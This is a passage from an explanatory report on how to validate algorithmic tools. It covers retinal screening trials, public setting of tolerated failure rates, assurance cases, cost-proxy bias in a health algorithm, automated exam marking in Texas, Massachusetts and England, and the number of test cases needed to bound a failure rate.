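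| Operating threshold | The score above which version 3.2 flags a patient, fixed before the test. Clinics cannot change it. |
| Tolerated failure rate | The tool misses at most 15% of people with the disease and wrongly flags at most 17.5% of people without it. |
| Confidence level | A tool that exceeds either limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that limit. |
| No result | After three failed attempts, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. They refer anyone who still has no result to an eye specialist, and testers count that person as flagged. At most 10% of people may end up in this group. |

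An exam board or a welfare agency could fill in the same nine rows. For a program that marks essays, "no result" might mean that it passes an unusual script to a human examiner. A welfare score needs at least two limits on its failure rate, one for proper claims that the agency wrongly investigates and one for improper claims that it misses.

The choice of reference standard can change a system's measured performance considerably. A version almost identical to IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed. In the IDx-DR trial, the graders had stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and sensitivity was 87%. Both figures were accurate, and some of the difference probably came from the trial's novice photographers and less selected patients.

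The rule for handling missing results also affects the measured sensitivity. In the trial, 33 of the 852 people with a completed reference grade got no result from the tool, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. (The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives 38 people instead of 33, again with 10 who had the disease.) The published sensitivity excludes people without a result. A clinic that refers all of them to a specialist finds 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%), while one that refers none of them finds 173 (83%). Under the FDA's labelling, clinics should retest or refer such patients immediately, so the higher figure depends on staff following that instruction.

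Finally, an estimate can exceed a target without showing that the true value does. The trial's target for sensitivity was 85%, and its estimate was 87.2%, but the formal test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 18%, so the result would not support the claim in the table, which allows a miss rate of at most 15%.

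A newer tool, AEYE-DS, came closer to this standard. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, report its trials in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The sensitivity goal was 82%, and in the first trial the lower end of the interval was 83.3%. That result does support a claim of "at least 82%", although the goal was lower than IDx-DR's.

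### Who should set the tolerated failure rate

No calculation shows that 15% is the right limit. The company discussed its targets for IDx-DR with the FDA, and Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the figures reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements. The number of patients a company expects to recruit is a practical matter and a poor reason for tolerating a particular number of missed cases.

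In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the two decisions. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the input domain, ε. The domain is the range of input variation, such as glare on a lens or a reworded question, over which δ applies. The developer then uses a statistical tool to put an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

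Levy and Perl's main reason is that δ is a value judgement. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. If no authority makes this judgement openly, developers make it privately when they choose a training objective or a threshold. Levy and Perl want a public record that affected people can contest. Fixing δ and ε in advance also lets anyone retest the system against the same values and confirm or refute the certificate. They give developers a say in the input domain, since developers know what inputs to expect, but not in the choice of δ.

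Levy and Perl don't explain how the authority should reach its decision. Their precedent is aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which experts settled on over decades. They acknowledge that many uses of AI have no comparable accident record or social consensus to draw on. A badly chosen input domain would also undermine the certificate, because the test would leave out conditions the system encounters in use.

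One objection is that harms differ in kind. A person whose retinopathy is missed can lose their sight, whereas a false alarm usually leads to an unneeded appointment. The FDA weighed the two separately, and considered missed cases tolerable partly because the disease progresses slowly and later screening gives another chance to find it. Yet Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, so the next screening may come late. Missed cases also vary in severity. Judged against the photographs, IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, but only 1 of the 38 whose sight was threatened.

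Another objection is that a single number hides who bears the errors. Levy and Perl treat δ as a budget and divide it among different conditions of use:

total failure rate ≈ Σ (share of use under condition *i*) × (failure rate under condition *i*) ≤ δ

Suppose 90% of the patients with retinopathy have clear lenses, and the tool misses 10% of them. The other 10% have cataracts, and the tool misses 60% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, so the tool meets the limit in the table. A tool that missed 15% of both groups would have the same overall rate. The formula gives rare conditions little weight, which makes sense when the condition is a scratched camera lens but not when it is cataracts in a minority of patients. Levy and Perl state that their framework does not address fairness.

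The IDx-DR trial suggests that this concern is realistic. Black participants made up 28% of the 819 people whose results the researchers could analyse, but 47% of the 73 whose results they could not. The paper reports no significant difference by race between these groups, although a simple comparison of the two shares suggests one. The tool did not cause all of these exclusions, since 40 of the 73 people lacked a reference grade. Still, readers cannot detect the imbalance from the published sensitivity.

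A limit should also be compared with current practice. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. An authority that required software to find 95% of cases might leave patients with a less accurate examination, or none.

These objections count more against using a single number than against the division of labour. An authority can still set the limits before the test, with one for each serious kind of error and one for each group likely to fare badly. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that assessors should consider the severity, distribution and reversibility of errors. For a retinal tool, the natural authority is the medical regulator, advised by clinicians and patients. For a welfare score, it should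 probably be a ministry or legislature, because the agency that runs the score benefits from the savings.

### Assurance cases

Even a precise claim needs an argument that the evidence supports it. Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil write this argument down as an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. It starts with a main claim, divides it into sub-claims that should together establish it, and attaches evidence to each one. Many engineers also record "defeaters", specific doubts that would defeat the claim if correct. A doubt may concern the claim itself (the tool misses too many people) or the link between claim and evidence (the trial's patients were unlike those the tool will be used on). The engineer can answer the doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on record as an open risk.

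Here is a sketch for a clinic that wants to use the invented tool, assuming that the tool's trial produced the same results as the IDx-DR trial. The main claim is that the clinic can rely on the tool to decide which patients to refer.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference standard identifies people who need a specialist. | Three readers graded each set of photographs without knowing the tool's result. | From photographs alone, the readers recognised only 6 of the 19 cases of central swelling that the depth scan revealed. | Count the scan findings as disease too. Sensitivity is then 85.9%. |
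| The tool stays within its error limits when clinic staff use it. | Newly trained staff ran the tool at 10 primary care clinics. | The true miss rate could be 18%, and the limit is 15%. | Run a larger trial or claim a higher miss rate. |
| Patients whom the tool flags, or for whom it gives no result, see a specialist. | None from the trial, which ended with the tool's output. | Patients may not attend, or staff may not refer them. | Check the clinic's referral and attendance records. |

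With the argument set out like this, a reviewer can see that the third sub-claim has no evidence yet. The reviewer may also notice that the argument needs another sub-claim, that this clinic's patients resemble those in the trial. Both gaps would be easy to overlook in a long technical file.

The method depends on people looking for doubts in earnest. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. An assurance case written to justify a hospital's earlier purchase could fail in the same way.

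### The Validity Case

An assurance case can be about any property of a system. Mukundan and colleagues propose a version called a Validity Case for systems that produce claims about people. The institution relying on an output would have to explain what the output means, where the data and labels came from, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to the people concerned. It would also have to state how far it will rely on the output, who will answer challenges, and which changes will trigger a new assessment. Providers would supply evidence about the system's capabilities, and deployers would justify their own use of it.

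The evidence has to establish construct validity (that the output measures what people say it measures), internal validity and external validity. Internal validity, which Mukundan and colleagues define more broadly than most researchers do, means that the study justifies the conclusion for the setting in which it took place. If a hospital photographed most of its diseased patients with one camera and most of its healthy patients with another, a network could learn to recognise the camera instead of the disease. If the developers then split the photographs at random into training and test sets, both sets would contain the same clue, and the network would still score well. External validity means that the conclusion also holds for the people, period and workflow of the institution's intended use.

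An assessor can reach one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or refrain from relying on the output.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the output for that use only, with monitoring.
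- If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

The last consequence goes further than many approval procedures, which cover future sales but do not revisit earlier decisions. It is unknown whether the Validity Case works in practice. Mukundan and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach consistent findings and whether decisions improve, and warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

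### Why more data may not reveal a hidden trait

Their most general argument concerns non-identifiability. A quantity is non-identifiable when different values of it would produce exactly the same observations. Suppose that a welfare agency has records of 1,000 claimants, 200 of whom reported a change in income late. Officials want to treat late reporting as a sign of dishonesty. Honesty is a hidden trait with two states, and the records do not contain it. Here are two accounts of the same invented records:

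| | Account A: dishonest | Account A: honest | Account B: dishonest | Account B: honest | Total in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Reported on time | 40 | 760 | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Under account A, 80% of late reporters are dishonest, compared with 5% of the others. Under account B, the share is 10% in both groups, so late reporting is unrelated to honesty. Both accounts fit the records, because in each row the dishonest and honest claimants add up to the observed total. If the agency collected a million records of the same kind, it would know the share of late reporters very precisely, but the records would still fit both accounts.

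In general, let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for the hidden trait. Any account of both has the form p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*), where q(*z* | *o*) is the share of people with the same records who have each state of the trait. Summing over *z* gives p(*o*) whatever q is, so the data determine p(*o*) but place no constraint on q.

The agency needs a different kind of evidence, such as interviews or records of who received the letter explaining the rules. It could also rely on an assumption that excludes one account, if it can justify that assumption. If it has neither, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified under every remaining account. Correcting the payments is reasonable under both A and B. Fining everyone who reported late would be very hard to defend under B, where 180 of the 200 are honest.

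The argument doesn't rule out predicting who will report late, which the agency can observe and check. It also assumes that nothing outside the records constrains q, though in practice some background knowledge often does.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong target

The best-known example in healthcare is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

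As a predictor of cost, the algorithm worked almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, average costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A test against recorded costs would have found little wrong. But at the 97th percentile, the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

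The reason was that health systems spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible causes include difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust and discrimination. A low bill can mean that a patient is healthy or that a sick patient received little care, and cost records alone cannot distinguish the two. Obermeyer and colleagues could distinguish them because they also had diagnoses and test results. They calculated that if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally healthy, the Black share of automatically selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The problem occurred even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

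Human review corrected little of it. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The trade-off was modest. The top 3% under the third model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the first, but for more of the illness.

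The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with an index of health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%. The new target still needs its own justification. Doctors can count only the conditions they have diagnosed, so patients with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, and even an accurate prediction of illness does not test that assumption.

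## Checking that a score measures what it is said to measure: automated marking

Developers of automated essay markers face the same difficulty as the makers of the health algorithm. They want to measure how well a student writes, but they have to train on examiners' marks. A program that learns to reproduce those marks also reproduces whatever else influenced the examiners. Exam bodies have a well-established routine for checking that a machine's marks agree with human ones, but it is harder to show that the marks reflect the quality of the writing.

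### The validation routine in Texas

Texas has used a scoring engine for written answers in STAAR, its annual school tests, since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* documents one round of reading and writing tests, with 24 written questions (8 of them essays) and about 9.7 million answers. The work went through four stages:

1. **Training.** The contractor, Cambium Assessment, trained the engine on marked answers from earlier trials of each question. It then retrained the engine on answers from the live test, holding back 15% of that sample for testing.
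2. **Comparison with people.** Human readers marked a random tenth or so of all answers without seeing the engine's marks. A second reader also marked every essay and a quarter of the short answers in human hands, which showed how often two people agree.
3. **Subgroup checks.** Analysts repeated the comparison for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for poorer students and for those still learning English.
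4. **Routing.** A separate model estimated how likely each engine mark was to match a human one. People marked the answers with the lowest estimates, along with those that had odd vocabulary or improbable scores, and their mark was final.

People decided the final mark for 28% of answers. The engine gave some essays zero without anyone reading them, including those of eight words or fewer (about 5% of essays) and those copied mostly from the question paper (about 4%).

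### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two markers is quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones and corrects for agreement expected by chance. In an invented example, an examiner and a machine each grade the same 100 essays from 1 to 4.

| Examiner's grade | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Machine gives 4 | Total |
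|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree exactly on 64 essays. Each disagreement counts as the square of its size, so a difference of one grade counts as 1, two grades as 4 and three grades as 9. Here the two differ by one grade on 36 essays, which gives a total of 36.

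The next step is to work out the total if the machine had handed out the same number of each grade at random. It would then give a 4 to about 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 of the essays that the examiner graded 1, and these alone would add 4 × 9 = 36. Across the whole table the chance total is 210. In general, with O for the observed counts and E for the chance counts,

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

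which here is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose a second machine also matches the examiner on 64 essays, but 12 of its 36 errors confuse grade 1 with grade 4, and the other 24 confuse grade 2 with grade 3. Its kappa is only 0.37, although its exact agreement is the same.

Kappa also depends on how much the students' grades vary. If the examiner and the first machine had marked a class in which half the students deserved a 2 and half a 3, the same 36 one-grade errors would give a kappa of 0.28. An exam board should therefore be wary of comparing a kappa from a national test with one from a selective college.

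### The 2012 thresholds and their use today

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed the acceptance thresholds that much of the industry adopted. The kappa between machine and human marks must be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans. The average machine mark should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human mark, or within 0.10 for any subgroup. The reason for 0.70 is that a machine correlating at that level with human marks accounts for about half of their variation (0.70 squared is 0.49). This threshold is a convention, and is of little help in deciding how many wrong grades students can tolerate.

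Texas still used the first three of these thresholds in 2024, and added a rule that exact agreement must be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human figure. But it kept the 0.15 limit for subgroups instead of tightening it to 0.10. This probably mattered for one third-grade question, on which the engine's average score was 0.91 out of 2 and the human average was 0.81, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. With an overall gap that large, the gap for girls, boys or both would almost certainly have exceeded 0.10.

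On the short answers in the random sample, two human readers agreed 84.8% of the time, and the engine agreed with the final human mark 87.1% of the time. These figures do not show that the engine marks better than a person, because the design favours the engine. Cambium had used roughly a quarter of these short answers to retrain it. The final human mark also included an expert's corrections where two readers had differed, whereas the human figure compares uncorrected readers. The separate test sample, which the engine had not trained on, consisted mainly of answers on which two readers had agreed, and those are probably easier to mark. These problems limit the comparison but do not suggest that the engine did badly.

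A buyer should ask for more than kappa, because kappa can be high even when many marks differ. For the tenth-grade essay, the engine's mark for ideas, out of 6, had a kappa of 0.87 with the human mark, but the two marks matched exactly for only 50% of students and differed by at least two points for 12%.

Routing worked as intended because the engine correctly identified the answers it had trouble marking. On the low-confidence short answers, its agreement with human readers fell to 72.5%. Agreement between two human readers also fell, to 78.9%, so sending a doubtful answer to one person gives the student a somewhat more reliable mark, but it is still uncertain.

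### Human marks as a reference standard

Exam boards in England test their examiners with "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. Ofqual used these data to estimate how often a student would get the grade that senior examiners considered correct. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* gives the average probability as about 95% in French, 85% in physics and just over 50% in English literature. In Ofqual's 2018 update to *Marking consistency metrics*, the figures ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature.

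The meaning of these figures is disputed. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, treats every departure from the senior examiner's grade as an error. Ofqual objects in its update that the figures would be somewhat higher if they counted every legitimate mark, not only the senior examiner's. Ofqual is right that "wrong" is too strong for some of these grades. But the distinction is little comfort to a student who misses a university place because a different examiner gave the script a lower but legitimate mark.

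EdCentral reports around 330,000 grade challenges in 2024 and almost 75,000 changed grades. Schools mostly challenge grades they already doubt, so successful appeals do not establish the error rate for all grades either.

Unreliable human marks limit what any comparison with them can show. If a single examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.75, as in the earlier example of true and observed scores, the marks of two such examiners would correlate at 0.75. A machine that always gave a student's true score would correlate with either examiner's marks at √0.75, or about 0.87. A machine can therefore agree with examiners more than they agree with each other simply because it has less random error.

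Shared bias can produce the same result. If all examiners are slightly too generous to long essays, a machine that learns this habit will match their marks better than one that ignores length. An exam board cannot tell from high agreement which kind of machine it has bought. Averaging several examiners' marks for each test script would remove much of the random error, but not the shared bias.

### Matching the marks for the wrong reasons

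In a timed exam, better writers usually write more and use a wider vocabulary, so a program can predict marks fairly well from length and word choice without evaluating the argument. As long as students don't try to game the program, this omission may hardly show in the figures for its agreement with human markers.

Researchers have exposed the weakness with essays written to deceive scoring engines. In 2001 the US testing company ETS invited writing experts and others to try to fool its own engine, e-rater. One of them wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the result its top score. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Several commercial engines gave its essays high marks. ETS researchers later developed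 a filter that detects BABEL essays, but this does not show that the engine assesses reasoning.

Defenders of these engines argue that nobody in a real exam submits computer-generated nonsense, and that a student who can write long, varied and correct sentences can usually write a good essay too. This argument is reasonable for a practice test but weaker when the marks have consequences, because teachers can coach students to write in ways that score well. ETS itself lists the quality of argument and the factual correctness of claims among the things human raters can judge.

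Williamson, Xi and Breyer ask for five kinds of evidence, and agreement with human markers is only one of them. The machine's capabilities must fit the purpose of the test. Its marks should relate sensibly to independent measures, such as students' coursework grades, and remain reliable across different questions and versions of the test. The developer should also examine the consequences for students and subgroups. An exam board can add some simple checks. For example, it can double an essay's length by repetition or replace its evidence with false claims, and see whether the mark moves in the right direction.

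### Language models as markers

Older marking engines measure features that their designers chose, and an expert can trace how each feature contributed to a mark. Joanna Williamson contrasts them with general-purpose language models, which can mark a new question from written instructions without training on marked answers. That would suit English exams, where the questions are new each time. But the exam board loses some control, because a language model may give the same script different marks on different occasions, nobody outside the developer can fully specify its training data, and its explanation for a mark may not be the real reason.

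Jonas Flodén's *Grading exams using large language models* (2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with university teachers on 463 answers from three master's-level exams in Sweden. The model marked each answer at least three times. Its total was within 10% of the teachers' total for 70% of exams, but it gave the same grade for only 30%, with another 45% one grade away. It also tended to avoid very high and very low marks, which compresses the results and hurts the best students most. Current models are far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would mark. It is still worth testing whether they avoid extreme marks, because a marker that stays near the middle can have an acceptable average error.

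In a 2024 study, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 US school essays on a six-point scale, without training it on human marks. Its marks were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' on average, and about 1.1 points lower for essays by Asian American students. An exam board could add 0.9 points to every mark to correct the average difference, but the marks for Asian American students would still be about 0.2 points lower than the human raters' on average.

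More favourable results come from industry. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that achieved more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of answers, with people reviewing the low-confidence cases. The association, which represents providers as well as exam bodies, does not say what kinds of question these were or how often human markers agreed on them. These details matter because 91% agreement could be poor in mathematics but would be remarkable in English literature.

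Williamson concludes that the evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each qualification needs evidence from its own students and question types. Since a provider can replace the underlying model at any time, that evidence should also name the model version.

### Disputed marks in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas's introduction of machine scoring was contentious from the start. The Texas Tribune (2024) quotes the head of a school administrators' association who thought there should have been some consensus on whether the method was fair. The Dallas Express reported that 8 in 10 written responses on the autumn 2023 English II exam scored zero, though a state official denied that the scoring engine was the cause. The superintendent of Dallas schools later told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were scoring zero.

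The spring 2024 data offer some support for the official's view, though they do not cover the autumn exam. The average engine mark on each essay was close to the average human mark, so the engine did not generally give lower marks than people did. The marking rules also allow a zero for a genuine attempt, and a zero for ideas automatically means a zero for grammar and spelling.

In 2025, schools asked for human rescoring of roughly 21,600 reading tests out of more than 3 million, and nearly 6,200 gained points, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The 28% that gained points can't be read as an error rate, because schools chose which tests to submit and, under the state's rules, a review can only raise a score. Two human readers also disagree on about 15% of short answers, and each test has two of these and an essay, so a fresh reading would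 have raised some scores even if a person had marked the tests the first time. The random sample is much better evidence about the engine because its marks can differ in both directions.

The disputed points still matter because Texas grades its schools from A to F partly on these tests. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores after rescoring, with some rising from an F to a D. Districts with the money and staff to request reviews may gain an advantage over those without. A bill in the state's 2025 legislative session proposed that an independent body certify the scoring method as valid and unbiased (Texas Legislature, 2025). The Dallas Regional Chamber expects a new assessment to replace STAAR in 2027–28 (*Dallas Region students make strides in high school math, science*), and any new questions will need new validation.

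A different kind of failure was discovered in Massachusetts in summer 2025, when a third-grade teacher in Lowell read her students' essays from MCAS, the state tests, and noticed that some scores made no sense. NBC10 Boston reported that the testing contractor, Cognia, found incorrect AI scores on about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays statewide. The state had the affected essays rescored and corrected the results in August.

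People had been giving 10% of the AI-scored essays a second reading. If they chose these essays at random, their sample would have contained about 140 of the faulty scores among tens of thousands of sound ones, too few to shift an average or a kappa noticeably. A fault this rare calls for an individual check of every large disagreement and every zero given to an essay of normal length. It also helps if teachers can see the essays alongside the scores.

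### England's 2020 grades

England's 2020 exam grades are the clearest case of a plausible overall result with unreliable individual grades, although they involved no marking or machine learning. England cancelled its exams that year when the pandemic closed schools. Schools instead proposed a grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's statistical model then predicted each school's spread of grades, mainly from its results in previous years, with an adjustment for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The model assigned those grades to students in rank order, except that students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers had proposed.

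Suppose a school had 20 chemistry students and the model predicted one A*, three As and six Bs, with lower grades for the rest. The student ranked fifth would get a B, however good their work was. If nobody at the school had got an A* in recent years, the best student might be unable to get one.

The national results looked sensible, with about 28% of A-level grades in England at A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019 and the roughly 38% that schools had proposed. But the model had lowered about 39% of the proposed grades, and after protests the government abandoned it four days after results day. Students received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one.

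Such errors don't show up in the national distribution of grades, which stays the same if two students are given each other's grades. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data, comparing its predictions with real grades. A large minority of A-level grades did not match, even though the test used the order of students' actual exam marks in place of teachers' rankings. In 2020 the model had to rely on teachers' rankings, which were probably less accurate. Some mismatch was unavoidable given how unreliable exam grades are, but Ofqual had evidence of the problem before any student received a result.

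### What examination regulators allow

According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, England bars AI from being the sole marker because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person". Ofqual (2024) also gives bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency as reasons for caution. It does not class a computer as AI if the computer applies marking rules set by experts and cannot adapt beyond them, so the rule does not affect automatic marking of multiple-choice papers. In January 2026 Ofqual's chief regulator told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A levels (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

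Policies on automated marking vary outside England. Australia's education ministers dropped a plan to have machines mark the writing section of NAPLAN, the national school tests, in a decision reported in January 2018. Texas and Massachusetts let machines give most or many of the marks, with people checking a sample. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* mentions countries that want to move faster than England, but it doesn't name them, and RM sells marking software.

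There are some strong arguments for automated marking. A conventional engine gives the same essay the same mark every time, whereas people tire and their standards drift. It can return results within minutes, and Texas expected automated marking to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Exam boards also have to recruit, train and monitor human markers, who still often disagree in essay subjects, so requiring perfect agreement from a machine would set a standard that no examiner meets.

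When 1,000 examiners each have their own habits, some of the unfairness averages out across questions and students, whereas a single marking engine applies the same mistake to everyone who writes in a certain way. The best use of automated marking for now is probably quality assurance, which Williamson calls promising. A person marks every script, the engine marks it independently, and a senior examiner reviews the large disagreements. This saves much less money than replacing the examiners, but it can catch human errors that nobody currently finds. It also gives the exam board evidence of how the engine performs on the board's own questions and students, provided that senior examiners also re-mark a random sample of the scripts on which person and engine agreed.

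## How many test cases a failure rate requires

An exam board that re-marks a random sample of scripts has to decide how many to include. The fault in Massachusetts affected about 1 essay in 540. A random sample of 300 essays would have had a 57% chance of containing no faulty scores, and the state would have had to re-read about 1,600 essays for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same calculation applies when a vendor tells a hospital that its tool made no errors in testing.

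### Tests without failures

Let p be the share of cases on which a system fails. A failure is whatever the claim counts as one, such as a missed patient or a mark two grades too low. If testers draw cases independently and at random, the system handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 1% of cases gets through 100 cases without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 cases is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers solve

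(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 test cases with no failures. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free cases, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes 29,956. For a small failure rate p, the number of cases required is approximately 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

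The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a system that passes has a failure rate below 1% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

Kaur's formulas show that a test without failures provides less evidence for distinguishing between two failure rates when both are very low. Suppose an assessor considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 cases without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

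### Tests with some failures

If a system fails on 3 of 300 test cases, the observed failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. These limits come from the standard exact method, called Clopper-Pearson. If the true rate were 2.9%, three or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.2%, three or more would be equally rare. An assessor who needs only the upper limit can assign the whole 5% error probability to that side, which lowers the limit to 2.6%.

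A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases to support a given limit on the failure rate, but many good systems fail it. Testers can allow some failures if they use more cases. The table shows four designs, each of which gives a system with a 1% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
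|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | almost 100% |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this kind of planning for safety-related AI. Testers assume, for example, that the true failure rate is half the limit, then limit the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. They have to choose the test design in advance, because a vendor that starts with 299 cases and extends the test whenever a failure occurs gives a bad system several chances to pass.

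The number of cases required grows quickly as the true failure rate approaches the claimed limit, a problem that *CORE-RL* (2026) also describes in tests of simulated robots. The provider of the invented retinal tool claims that it misses at most 15% of people with the disease, and the trial must have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a worse tool. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 87.2% (a miss rate of 12.8%), which the IDx-DR trial estimated from 198 people with the disease. A trial would then need about 2,000 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim. A claim to miss at most 20% would need only about 220, so the provider could save most of the trial's cost by claiming slightly less.

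### Prevalence, subgroups and clusters

To set a limit on the rate of missed patients, a trial needs 299 people who have the disease. If one person in ten has it, the trial must recruit about 2,990 people, and if one in a hundred has it, about 29,900. Recruiting people already diagnosed is cheaper, but their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect.

Testing subgroups separately multiplies the number of cases again. If 299 cases are split equally among ten groups, each group has about 30, and a result with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10% in any one group. Showing a rate below 1% in every group takes 299 cases per group, or 2,990 in total. That is enough if the provider will approve the tool only when all ten groups pass. If the provider instead approves it for whichever groups pass, and the true failure rate is 1% in all ten, the chance of wrongly approving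 it for at least one is about 40%. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, each can have only a 0.5% risk of error. Solving 0.99^n = 0.005 gives 528 cases per group, or 5,280 in total.

Cases from the same place also tell testers less than independent ones. Patients at one clinic share a camera, staff and a local population, so failures tend to occur together. If each clinic contributes m cases and the correlation between outcomes within a clinic is ρ, then n cases carry roughly as much information as

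n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 3,000 cases from 30 clinics and a correlation of 0.02, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, and the test is worth about 1,000 independent cases. A clean result then rules out failure rates above 0.3%, whereas 3,000 independent cases would rule out rates above 0.1%. Adding patients at the same 30 clinics can never raise the effective number above 30/0.02 = 1,500. To match 2,995 independent cases, the vendor needs about 90 clinics with 100 patients each. A test without failures can't reveal the correlation, so testers have to take it from earlier studies or assume a cautious value.

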